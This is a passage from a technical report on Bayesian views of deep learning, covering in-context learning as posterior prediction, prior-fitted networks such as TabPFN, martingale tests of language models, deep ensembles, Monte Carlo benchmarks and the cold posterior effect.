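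A 2020 linguistics experiment, described by Griffiths and colleagues, gives some evidence that a learned starting point behaves like a prior. McCoy and co-authors used MAML to train a network on artificial languages whose syllables followed patterns common in human languages. Starting from the learned weights, the network could acquire features of a new language that were absent from the examples it had seen, while a network with random starting weights could not.

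### The best predictor under cross-entropy

A network can also adapt to a new task without changing its weights if the task's examples are part of its input. Language models do this when a prompt contains a few worked examples before the question, a behaviour known as in-context learning. The forward pass then performs the adaptation that gradient steps perform in MAML.

To train such a network, we draw a task t from a prior p(t), generate a context c of examples from that task, and then generate one more input x with its outcome y. The network outputs a probability q(y|x,c), and the loss is −log q(y|x,c). *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) and *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) both prove that the predictor with the lowest expected loss is the posterior predictive distribution p(y|x,c).

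Fix a context c and an input x, and consider all the training sequences that contain them. The tasks behind those sequences follow the posterior p(t|c), assuming that x by itself says nothing about the task. The outcome y therefore occurs among them with probability

p(y|x,c) = ∫ p(y|x,t) p(t|c) dt

and the average loss on these sequences is

−Σy p(y|x,c) log q(y|x,c) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) does not depend on the network, so the loss is lowest when the KL divergence is zero, that is, when the network outputs p(y|x,c) for every context that can occur.

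Suppose each task is a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One third of training sequences start with two heads and one quarter start with three, so after two heads the next flip is heads 75% of the time. A network that minimises its loss must therefore predict heads with 75% probability, which is also what Bayes' rule gives. After two heads, a network that always predicted 50% for heads would have an average loss of 0.69, compared with 0.56 for the best prediction. The network does not need to be given the prior, the posterior or the information that coins have biases.

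The theorem holds for any architecture, but it does not guarantee that a particular network can represent the best predictor or that training will find it. It also does not cover contexts that never occur in training. The prior in the theorem is the distribution of the training tasks, whether or not that distribution represents anyone's beliefs.

*Learning Source Structure* (2026), a paper on sequence prediction, notes that a transformer must learn the family of possible sources and their prior during training, then infer a new source's parameters from the text so far. In terms of the coaching study, the weights store what is known about the population, and the activations estimate the effect in one school. Each weight is still a single value, so this too is closer to empirical Bayes.

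A network can nevertheless handle an extra level if the training data contain one. *Universal priors* (2026) trained a transformer on problems whose priors were themselves drawn at random, so the network had to infer both the prior and the individual unknowns. With 2, 5 or 10 candidate priors, the exact hierarchical Bayes estimate can be computed. The transformer's estimates differed from it by much less than the exact estimator's regret, which is its extra error from not knowing the right prior.

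### Prior-fitted networks

Müller and colleagues turned the theorem into a method of approximate inference. They write a program that samples datasets from a prior, hide some of the labels in each dataset, and train a transformer to predict the hidden labels from the rest. The trained transformer, called a prior-fitted network, can then take a real dataset as input and return predictions in one forward pass, without computing a posterior over tasks. The method only requires being able to sample from the prior, whereas Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs the posterior density up to a constant.

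The transformer is given no information about the order of the examples, so shuffling a dataset doesn't change the predictions. For numerical outcomes, it predicts a histogram whose bars are equally probable under the prior, which turns regression into classification.

Gaussian processes with fixed settings have exact predictions to compare against, and the network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from them. Its loss stayed close to the optimum for datasets of up to 2,000 examples, and the gap narrowed as the number of training datasets increased. Müller and colleagues then gave the kernel's settings, such as the smoothness of the functions, their own priors. This makes the model hierarchical in the ordinary sense, and it has no exact solution. The network's predictions scored better than those from choosing the most probable settings or from the No-U-Turn Sampler.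 The network was also more than 200 times faster than choosing the most probable settings and 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than the sampler.

Those speeds leave out the computation needed to train the network, which is done once for each prior. Griffiths and colleagues call this amortisation, because the training computation is spread over all later inferences. Training minimises the average error, so a network with limited capacity will be more accurate on datasets that are common under its prior than on rare ones.

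TabPFN applies the method to tables of data, such as patient records or customer lists. Its prior is a distribution over structural causal models, which are systems of equations specifying how some columns influence others. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), training used about 130 million synthetic datasets that shared features with real tables, such as nonlinear interactions and uneven noise.

The main benchmark for such models is TabArena, which *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) describes as 51 datasets on which prior-fitted networks are compared with decision-tree methods, conventional neural networks and others. TabArena ranks methods by Elo points, as in chess. In May 2026, a version of *TabPFN-3* (2026) that does extra computation at prediction time led AutoGluon 1.5, which combines many models and had four hours of tuning, by over 100 points.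 By September, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) led AutoGluon 1.6 by 130 points in a fifth of the time, and TabFM, a rival pretrained model, by 84 points in a tenth of the time. On the usual Elo scale, leads of 130 and 84 points mean winning about 68% and 62% of comparisons.

These results are good evidence that the synthetic prior suits real tables. They are weaker evidence that TabPFN approximates Bayesian inference, because nobody can compute the exact posterior under its prior to compare with its predictions.

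### Comparing transformers with exact posteriors

To test the inference itself, Agarwal and colleagues built tasks with known posteriors, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels. Each training sequence comes from a new random problem, and there are too many possible problems to memorise.

In the simplest task, the network sees some pairs from a random one-to-one mapping of the numbers 1 to 20 onto themselves and has to predict the partner of a new number. There are about 2.4×10^18 possible mappings. Under the exact posterior, every partner that has not yet appeared is equally likely, so with n partners left the entropy is log₂ n bits. The first pair cuts the options from 20 to 19, which lowers the entropy only from 4.32 to 4.25 bits. Going from 3 options to 2 removes 0.58 bits, and only the last step, from 2 to 1, removes a whole bit. Agarwal and colleagues are therefore wrong to remark that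 each revealed pair removes one bit.

A transformer with six layers and 2.67 million parameters matched these entropies with an average error of 0.003 bits, which is small even compared with the first drop of 0.07. Equal entropies don't guarantee equal predictions, since a network could split its probability evenly between two wrong partners instead of the two right ones. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also measured the KL divergence from the exact posterior, which was 0.0008 nats for new numbers. The mapping task is easy in that a network only has to rule out the numbers it has already seen as partners and spread its probability evenly over the others.

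Hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random from step to step and produces a visible symbol each time, are more demanding. Here there are five states and five symbols, and each sequence begins with a description of the probabilities. The exact posterior over the current state is computed by updating the old belief with the transition probabilities, multiplying by the probability of the new symbol under each state, and rescaling, with these operations repeated at every step. A transformer with nine layers and 2.68 million parameters was trained on sequences of 20 steps. Its entropy error was 0.000075 bits at 20 steps, 0.0125 at 30 and 0.029 at 50. The error grew smoothly with no jump at step 20, which suggests that the network had learned a procedure it could repeat. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a version without attention in the top two layers, the error was 0.0016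 bits at 20 steps but 1.79 at 50.

They also compared four architectures. Mamba and the LSTM read a sequence one step at a time and keep a running summary. In Mamba, the input controls how that summary changes, while the LSTM has a simpler set of gates. The multilayer perceptron, an ordinary feedforward network, received the whole sequence at once. In the recall task, the network receives 16 pairs of symbols and must later produce the partner of a given one.

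| Architecture | Mapping: entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov model: entropy error (bits) | Recall: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that inference has separate components: adding up evidence, carrying a belief forward through changes, and looking up stored items by content. In their account, the LSTM can do only the first, and Mamba does poorly at the last. The table supports this broad pattern, but not the ranking of Mamba above the transformer on hidden Markov models, because the transformer in that comparison had about 650 times the error of the tuned transformer of nearly the same size. Tuning therefore affects how closely a network approximates Bayes' rule, and an LSTM might also improve with different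 training.

In a regression task with three unknown coefficients and six examples, a transformer with 857,000 parameters had a KL divergence of 0.034 nats from the exact predictions, compared with 0.22 for the perceptron. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) compared a ten-layer transformer with the exact predictor for a prior that mixes several groups of tasks, and the transformer's approximation got worse as the numbers of groups and dimensions increased.

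### How belief changes from layer to layer

Agarwal and colleagues also looked inside the transformers, mainly the one for the mapping task. Attention compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position. In the first layer, the keys for different numbers were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.052 compared with 0.082 for random vectors, so the network could address each number separately. Removing one particular attention head there did far more damage than removing any other. In the middle layers, attention concentrated increasingly on the options that the evidence still allowed. In the last layers, the activations lay along a curve ordered by the entropy of the posterior.

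The attention patterns settled early in training, while the curve kept spreading out and the predictions became more precise. Removing any whole layer raised the error more than tenfold. This shows that every layer matters, but not that each one performs its own step of Bayes' rule, because a network that solved the problem some other way could be just as fragile. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) proposes a theoretical role for depth in which attention averages some statistic over the examples and the feed-forward blocks choose which statistic to measure next. The theory does not cover softmax attention, which standard transformers use.

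Smaller problems allow a more exact account. If a process has three hidden states, a belief about the current state is three probabilities that add to one, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) shows that a linear map recovers the correct point from the activations of a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol.

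This raises a puzzle, because the exact belief requires one update after another, while attention processes all positions at the same time. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, propose that attention computes an additive approximation:

belief = average belief + Σ (correction from each past symbol considered alone)

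The correction from a symbol n steps back shrinks by a factor of (1−3x)^n, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. If x = 0.15 and each state produces its own symbol 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time, a single symbol A raises the probability of state A from 33% to 60%. After two A's, the exact probability is 73.5% and the sum gives 74.7%. After a long run of A's, the exact probability levels off at 82%, but the sum reaches 93% because it counts overlapping evidence in full.

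Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on this family of processes. After the attention block, the activations had the pattern that the additive formula predicts, and after the feed-forward block, they had the pattern of exact beliefs. The activations matched the additive formula closely when states produced their own symbols 20% to 60% of the time, and less closely outside that range.

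The theory also makes a testable prediction about when a single attention head should fail. If x is greater than one third, 1−3x is negative, so the corrections must alternate in sign. At x = 0.5 they are multiplied by −0.5, then 0.25, then −0.125. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head should be unable to produce this pattern, while two heads with opposite outputs should be able to. In the experiments, one head learned an incomplete version of the triangle and predicted less well, and adding a second head fixed the problem. Coppola's theorem on transformers as belief propagation holds for any weights, whereas this theory predicts which weights a network should learn and when it should fail. It covers one-layer networks and a three-state process, and Piotrowski and colleagues leave open how the feed-forward block's correction works mathematically.

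### Which prior did the network learn?

A network that predicts well might have learned a different prior from the one its designers intended, and a single prediction often can't reveal this. For example, a 50% chance of heads is the right prediction both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin that has either two heads or two tails, when nobody knows which.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, separate such cases by having the network extend its own output into a long run of tosses, recording the proportion of heads, and repeating this many times. The first kind of coin would give proportions near one half, and the second would give 0 or 1. With an empty prompt, the distribution of these proportions shows the network's prior, and with some tosses in the prompt it shows the posterior. For a transformer trained on coins with evenly distributed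 biases, the method recovered a nearly flat prior and, after 32 tosses with five heads, a posterior close to the exact one, whose mean is 18%. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) similarly treats a transformer's choices before it has observed any rewards as its prior.

Aswadi and colleagues then trained networks on a fixed set of M tasks drawn from a broad distribution. The tasks were regressions, urns of coloured balls, and sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. Under the theorem, the best predictor in this case treats every new task as one of the M training tasks. With few tasks, the networks behaved this way. For regression with M = 8, the recovered prior was close to the eight training tasks. As M increased, the posteriors moved towards those of a network that had learned the broad distribution. At intermediate values such as M = 32, the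 networks first approximated the broad distribution, then switched to the memorised tasks with more training.

People usually want a network to generalise to new tasks, but when the set of training tasks is finite, doing so departs from the Bayesian optimum. We therefore can't tell from the theorem alone which of the two priors a real network will have after training.

On regression prompts unlike those in training, the posterior recovered by the method matched neither the memorising nor the generalising posterior. Aswadi and colleagues can't tell whether the network departs from both or the method breaks down. The method assumes that, in the long run, the network's predictions do not depend on the order of the examples, and nobody can yet verify this for a trained transformer. Tests of a related condition on TabPFN needed so many samples that the results were inconclusive.

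### Large language models and the martingale test

Language models train on text from unknown sources, so there is no exact posterior to compare with. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, instead test a condition that any Bayesian predictor must satisfy when the order of the data is irrelevant. The condition, called the martingale property, is that the prediction for the next observation must equal the prediction for any later one, given the same data:

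p(z at step n+1 | first n) = p(z at step n+k | first n)

For example, after three heads in four tosses and with a flat prior, the chance of heads is 2/3. It rises to 5/7 if the next toss is heads and falls to 4/7 if it is tails. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to exactly 2/3. If a model instead moved from 2/3 to 80% after heads and 60% after tails, the average would be 73%. Its predicted chance of heads would then rise, on average, after a toss it had only simulated, without any new data. Falck and colleagues call this introspective hallucination.

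The martingale property follows from exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the data has the same probability. By de Finetti's theorem, a predictor for a sequence that can continue indefinitely is exchangeable exactly when it corresponds to a prior over some unknown, with the data drawn independently from a distribution that depends on that unknown. A model that fails the martingale test therefore can't be Bayesian in this sense, though passing doesn't prove that it is.

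Falck and colleagues gave models a list of observations, let them generate more, and checked whether the average and the correlations drifted. They tested Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4, all released between 2020 and 2023. With 50 yes-or-no observations and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model, with GPT-4 the main exception. With 100 generated observations, more models fell outside that range. With normally distributed numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short descriptions of patients who did or did not have a symptom and a disease.

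Falck and colleagues also tested whether epistemic uncertainty shrinks at the known correct rate as data accumulate. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the correct rate. The researchers suggest that extra training in following instructions may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the yes-or-no data.

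Some drift is unavoidable in an approximate system. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues therefore rely mainly on short sequences and remove outliers. The failures on normally distributed numbers occurred even under these lenient conditions.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their tests support a narrower conclusion, because they assume a model that treats the list as exchangeable. Under the cross-entropy theorem, the ideal predictor is the posterior predictive under the training distribution, and in ordinary text the order of a list often matters, as when prices rise or scores are sorted. A perfect Bayesian predictor of text would give some probability to a trend, so its predictions for later items could differ from its prediction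 for the next one. But if any prior over text is allowed, the claim that the models are Bayesian is nearly impossible to refute, as with the implicit priors of MAML.

The failure matters to users whichever explanation is right. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial with results from 50 of its 100 patients. A company uses a language model to fill in the remaining results and decide whether to continue the trial. The order of the patients carries no information by design, yet the model's answer could depend on which patient it filled in first. Prior-fitted networks avoid part of this problem because their predictions don't depend on the order of the examples. Complete exchangeability also requires their predictions from 50 patients to be consistent with their predictions from 51, and the architecture does not guarantee that.

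## What the Bayesian view adds to uncertainty estimates

Suppose a network in the drug trial gives a patient a 50% chance of recovery. Perhaps half of all such patients recover, or perhaps the training data included too few similar patients to tell. More data would help only in the second case. A deterministic network outputs 0.5 in both cases, but with a posterior over the weights, we can sample many networks and check whether their predictions agree.

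### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Entropy measures the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. A recovery probability of p has entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. For predictions from several networks,

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

The average entropy on the right is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain on average if we knew which network was right. The disagreement is the epistemic part. Two pairs of equally probable networks show the difference:

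| Predictions of the two networks | Average prediction | Total entropy (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The 0.53 bits measure how much one outcome would reveal, on average, about which network is right. Suppose an identical patient recovers. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the network that predicted 0.9 from 50% to 90%, so our uncertainty about which network is right falls from 1 bit to 0.47. The prediction for the next such patient rises to 0.9×0.9 + 0.1×0.1, or 82%. With the other pair of networks, the recovery favours neither, and the prediction stays at 50%.

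For numerical outcomes, variances replace entropies. If one network predicts 10 and the other 14, each with noise variance 1, the total variance is 5, of which 1 comes from the noise and 4 from the disagreement.

The accuracy of the split depends on the collection of networks used to compute it. If every network makes the same mistake, the disagreement is zero and the formula gives zero epistemic uncertainty. Wilson attributes the overconfidence of ordinary networks to ignoring epistemic uncertainty. Correcting this requires a varied set of networks, each with roughly the right weight in the average.

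### Deep ensembles

The simplest way to get several networks is to train the same architecture repeatedly, each time from different random starting weights. We then average the networks' predictions. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell popularized this method in 2017 under the name deep ensembles. An ensemble of five networks needs five times the computation of one, but no new algorithm.

Wilson argues that an ensemble approximates the Bayesian posterior average. Ordinary training uses a single point of the posterior, while an ensemble uses several, each from a region of weights that make the data probable. Many Gaussian approximations stay near one peak of the posterior, where the networks often make similar predictions, whereas an ensemble finds different peaks. He also notes that an ensemble, like a posterior, collapses to one answer when there are enough data to single out one function.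 Some other ways of combining models do not collapse, because they assume that the truth is a mixture of models.

An ensemble's average may differ from the Bayesian one because the ensemble counts every member equally, whereas Bayes' rule weights regions of parameter space by their posterior probability. Suppose networks in region A predict 0.9 and those in region B predict 0.3, and that A has 80% of the posterior probability and B has 20%. The correct average is 0.78. If random starts lead to the two regions equally often, the ensemble gives 0.6.

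An ensemble can also miss the spread within a region. The two-weight model from the section on random weights had one training example, (1, 1), which doesn't constrain the difference between the weights. With weight decay, every member of an ensemble reaches the same MAP estimate, so their predictions for the input (1, −1) have a standard deviation of 0, when the correct value is 1.41.

Without weight decay, gradient descent changes only the sum of the two weights, not their difference. If the starting weights are draws from the prior, the ensemble's standard deviation at (1, −1) is 1.41, which matches the exact posterior. So in this linear model the ensemble samples the correct posterior for noise-free data, but only because we drew the starting weights from the prior and used no weight decay.

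### What holds in very wide networks

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out when this extends to neural networks. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. In the infinite-width limit this kernel stays constant during training, so we can write a formula for the trained network.

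Take one training input x0 with target t, and let r be the fraction of a correction at x0 that carries over to a new input x. Then

f_trained(x) = f_start(x) − r [f_start(x0) − t]

If the starting outputs at x and x0 have variance 1 and correlation k, the variance across an ensemble is

1 + r² − 2rk = (1 − k²) + (r − k)²

The term 1 − k² is the posterior variance of a noise-free Gaussian process with the kernel of the starting network. The ensemble variance equals it only if r = k. This holds when training changes only the last layer's weights, but training the earlier layers too usually makes r differ from k. With k = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the ensemble variance is 0.65 and the posterior variance is 0.64. So in this example an ordinary ensemble of very wide networks is close to the posterior, but it isn't a sample from it.

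Random network distillation needs only two networks. One has fixed random weights. The other is trained to match the first network's outputs on the training inputs, and its remaining error at a new input is the measure of uncertainty. The method does not use the labels. In the infinite-width limit this loses nothing, because the labels do not affect the variance of the predictions.

Zanger and colleagues prove that half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble. (One of their formulas omits the half, but their proof includes it.) In practical versions with K outputs, half the average squared error also has the same distribution as the variance of K+1 separately trained networks.

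Linking the error to Bayes' rule requires redesigning the fixed target so that the starting error has the neural tangent kernel as its covariance. This covariance then matches the kernel that governs training, which is equivalent to setting r equal to k, and the final error is an exact draw from a centred posterior. Adding that draw to an estimate of the posterior mean gives a posterior sample.

The proofs assume infinite width, normally distributed starting weights with a particular scaling, squared loss, and training to convergence in infinitely small steps. The match with ensembles also requires identical architectures. The posterior is that of a Gaussian process whose prior uses the tangent kernel, whereas Gaussian priors on the weights lead to the kernel from the section on wide layers. In a test with ten training points, the gap between the two measures of uncertainty shrank as the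 layers got wider. It is still an open question what happens in networks that learn features, which are the networks people use.

### Sampling the posterior of a real network

Checking how close a fast approximate method comes to the posterior requires a good estimate of the posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) set out to produce one, regardless of the computation required. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialised chips, mainly for a 20-layer convolutional network that classifies the CIFAR-10 photographs. Each draw took 70,248 gradient evaluations on the full training set of 40,960 images. Producing 720 draws from three chains took more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 passes to train the ordinary network.

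To check whether the chains had settled, they compared the variation between chains with the variation within each one. A ratio near 1 means that separate chains give similar results. The ratio was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Some individual weights had very large ratios. This matters less, since symmetries let different weights give the same function, but it means that the benchmark is a very good approximation to the posterior rather than an exact one.

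The table compares this reference with methods that need less computation. Agreement is the share of test images that a method and the reference assign to the same class. Total variation is the average distance between their predicted probabilities, from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for no overlap. The top row compares one chain with the other two. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds noise to gradient descent so that the weights keep moving through the posterior instead of settling.

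| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

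The ensemble came closer to the reference than mean-field inference, a standard Bayesian method, and about as close as Langevin dynamics. This is good evidence for the view of Wilson, who co-authored the benchmark. But none of the methods in the table agreed with the reference as well as the reference's own chains agreed with one another.

The methods rank differently on calibration. The single network was very overconfident, and all the averaging methods were somewhat underconfident. The ensemble and mean-field inference were the best calibrated, even though mean-field inference approximated the posterior worst among the averaging methods. Good calibration therefore does not show that a method is close to the posterior.

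Individual networks drawn from the posterior can also be badly calibrated even when their average is well calibrated. For some test images, the chain moved between networks that gave the true class a probability near 1 and networks that gave it a probability near 0. If two such networks give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, their average is 0.5 and their disagreement is 0.92 bits. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that this explains why the width of the prior made little difference in their tests, since a wider prior mostly makes already confident networks more confident.

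The result on corrupted images is the hardest to reconcile with the case for Bayesian methods, which people often recommend for changes in the data such as noise and blur. Averaged over all corruptions, the reference did no better than a single ordinary network and 6 points worse than the ensemble. Under the strongest corruptions, it did worse than the single network.

The two-weight model suggests a reason. At the input (1, −1), the MAP estimate predicts 0 because weight decay has shrunk the difference between the weights to zero. Posterior draws keep that difference at its prior spread, since the data never constrained it. If a corruption shifts an image in such an unconstrained direction, each sampled network adds its own random contribution to the prediction. This randomness correctly reflects what the data left undetermined, but it obscures the part of the prediction that the data did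 determine.

The reference did better at detecting unfamiliar images. Izmailov and colleagues tested whether the CIFAR-10 network's confidence could separate familiar images from photographs of house numbers. Given one image of each kind, the reference was more confident about the familiar one 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble. A specialised detection method reached 99%.

### Posteriors sharper than Bayes' rule allows

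The benchmark was partly an answer to an uncomfortable result from the year before. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, raised the posterior to a power:

p_T(w|D) ∝ [p(D|w) p(w)]^(1/T)

At a temperature T of 1 this is Bayes' rule. At lower temperatures the distribution concentrates on its peaks, as if we had seen each example 1/T times. In the tumour example from the beginning of the report, two settings of the weights had posterior probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 and predicted 90% and 30%. At T = 0.1 their probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, so the prediction rises from 63% to 83%. As T approaches zero, the prediction approaches the MAP prediction of 90%.

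If the model is right, no temperature should do better than 1 on average. Wenzel and colleagues sampled the weights of a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 by adding noise to gradient descent, in runs of 1,500 passes through the training data that produced 27 networks each. Both accuracy and cross-entropy improved considerably at temperatures below 0.1. For IMDB reviews, the best range was roughly 0.01 to 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the Bayesian average did worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Averages at low temperatures did better than both, which Wenzel and colleagues called the cold posterior effect.

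Wenzel and colleagues also found that earlier papers had been sharpening posteriors for years with little comment. Several had multiplied the KL penalty in variational inference by factors from 1/2 down to 0.00001. In one case the sharpening came from a coding mistake. They knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at a temperature of 1.

Their tests mostly suggested that the sampler did not cause the effect. On artificial data drawn from the model's prior, with small networks, exact Hamiltonian Monte Carlo agreed with the sampler that needs less computation, and both did best at T = 1. On real data, changing the number of examples in each gradient step did not remove the effect. By extrapolating to infinitely many networks, they estimated that longer sampling would not remove it either.

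The prior looked more suspicious. When they drew networks from a standard normal prior and ran them on the CIFAR-10 images, a typical network assigned nearly all the images to the same few classes, which is an implausible prior belief about photographs. Still, the effect remained at every variance they tried for the normal prior.

### Why might cooling help?

Image classifiers usually train with data augmentation, using randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each picture, and Wenzel and colleagues did the same. The usual loss counts one picture's copies as a single observation, though together they carry more information than one picture. If five copies were as informative as five new photographs, a temperature of 1/5 would be right. They are less informative than that, so the right temperature is hard to work out, and the loss no longer corresponds to the likelihood of any simple model.

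Izmailov and colleagues reran the 2020 code without data augmentation, and the effect vanished. In their own film-review experiments, which use no augmentation, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood of six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. They conclude that the effect is largely an artefact of augmentation.

But the 2020 study also found a cold posterior effect on film reviews, which augmentation can't explain. The two experiments used different samplers and different priors, with a variance of 1 in the 2020 study and about 1/40 in the later one. Either difference could be responsible. Wenzel and colleagues had also tried a version of the image network with a clean likelihood. They took the slightly inconclusive result to mean that cold posteriors remained, but Izmailov and colleagues describe the network's performance at T = 1 in that same experiment as near-optimal.

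Augmentation also improves accuracy. The ordinary network in the 2020 study, trained with augmentation on all 50,000 images, classified 92.2% of test images correctly. The Monte Carlo reference reached 89.6% without augmentation and with 18% fewer images, so a practitioner choosing between them would take the ordinary network.

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, point out that benchmark labels are curated and unusually clean. Common priors lead a network to expect noisy labels, so it learns too little from each one. If a picture obviously shows a ship, a second person's label would tell us almost nothing new. A cooler posterior can better express the belief that labels contain little noise.

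Laurence Aitchison's 2021 theory attributes cold posteriors to the way people curate datasets. Suppose a dataset keeps an image only when three people independently agree on its label. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, it gives a probability of 0.9³ that all three people choose that class. The likelihood ratio between this network and one that gives the correct class 0.6 is then about 3.4 per image instead of 1.5, as if the likelihood had a temperature of 1/3. On this account, the sharpened likelihood is the correct one because the standard likelihood leaves out how people collected the data.

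For Gaussian process regression, Adlam and colleagues show that the posterior at any temperature is an ordinary posterior under a changed prior, so choosing the temperature from data is a form of empirical Bayes. Cooling to temperature T multiplies both the prior variance and the noise variance by T. At T = 0.1, the prediction in the section on wide layers would keep its mean of 0.55, but its variance would fall from 0.67 to 0.067. Classification has no such exact equivalence.

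**Poor priors.** A 2022 study by Vincent Fortuin and co-authors found that heavy-tailed priors could improve predictions and weaken the effect when the posterior was sampled. But the Monte Carlo benchmark found only small differences between priors on the film reviews, where three prior shapes gave accuracies of 86.3% to 86.9%.

The most recent explanation is approximation error, which can occur even when nothing is wrong with the model. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression, where the exact posterior is available. Mean-field inference is overconfident about the weights, as statisticians usually say, but its predictions are on average underconfident for inputs that resemble the training data.

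The mean-field approximation to the two-weight model was underconfident at (1, 1) and overconfident at (1, −1). Cooling the posterior to T = 0.52 corrects the variance at the first input, but correcting it at the second requires heating the posterior to T = 11. Odgers and colleagues prove that the ratios of approximate to exact variance average 1 over the natural directions of the posterior. Here the ratios are 1.91 and 0.09. Overconfidence in some directions therefore requires underconfidence in others, and the underconfident direction is the one in which the data vary most.

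The problem gets worse with more weights. Suppose there is a single training example, whose input has length 1 and is spread evenly over all the weights, and the noise variance is 0.1. The correct variance for that input is 0.09, against 1 under the prior. The mean-field variance is 0.17 with two weights and 0.99 with 1,024, so with many weights, training barely reduces the variance even for the training input. On real regression datasets with 500 fixed features, the best temperature was below 1 for the training data and for similar test data. It was always higher for unfamiliar inputs, and often above 1. The evidence for neural networks is thinner. On one small artificial dataset, a network of width 512 gave much wider intervals than one of width 16.

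### Where the question stands in 2026

*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) tested these explanations against one another. The experiments used no data augmentation, so augmentation could not have caused the effect in them. On three image datasets, they combined four shapes of prior, from Gaussian to Cauchy, with seven inference methods and temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001.

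The inference method mattered a great deal, but the shape of the prior made almost no difference. Two mean-field methods showed a strong cold posterior effect and had the lowest accuracy even at their best temperature. The Laplace approximation gave mixed results. Methods that train a group of networks and push them to differ from one another showed the weakest cold posterior effect, and they often matched or beat an ordinary network.

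This fits the approximation-error account well, since the effect was strongest where the theory predicts, but it is not conclusive because nobody had the exact posterior for these networks. Cheng and colleagues also chose learning rates by accuracy, which may have hurt the uncertainty measures, and they kept the scale of each prior fixed. They cite a 2022 study in which the effect persisted even with augmentation properly built into the model.

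Cooling the posterior probably helps for more than one reason. It at least partly corrects the error from a mean-field approximation, and with augmented or curated images it may correct the likelihood. Neither is a reason to give up Bayes' rule, but a user who tunes the temperature on held-out data is no longer reporting the uncertainty that the stated prior and likelihood imply.

Adjusting the temperature is a crude repair. Many programs sharpen the likelihood but not the prior, which is the same as shrinking the KL penalty. In the Gaussian process example, this would move the mean from 0.55 to 0.60 and lower the variance from 0.67 to 0.64, whereas a true cold posterior leaves the mean unchanged. In very wide networks, mean-field inference ignores the data and returns the prior. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, examine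 whether sharpening the likelihood can prevent this.

The analysis covers networks with one hidden layer of M linear units, with T shrinking as M grows. T has to shrink like 1/√M to recover the correct mean but like 1/M to recover the correct variance, so no schedule of this kind recovers both. At a width of 10,000, ignoring constants, T would be 1/100 for the mean and 1/10,000 for the variance.

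At the colder setting, the variance is correct, but the mean is the plain least-squares fit. The exact mean is that fit multiplied by α/(α+d), where α is the number of examples divided by the noise variance and d is the number of inputs. This shrinkage is partial pooling again, and sharpening the likelihood to fix the variance removes it. The result covers only linear networks with a fixed number of examples and uncorrelated inputs.

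### Does every layer have to be random?

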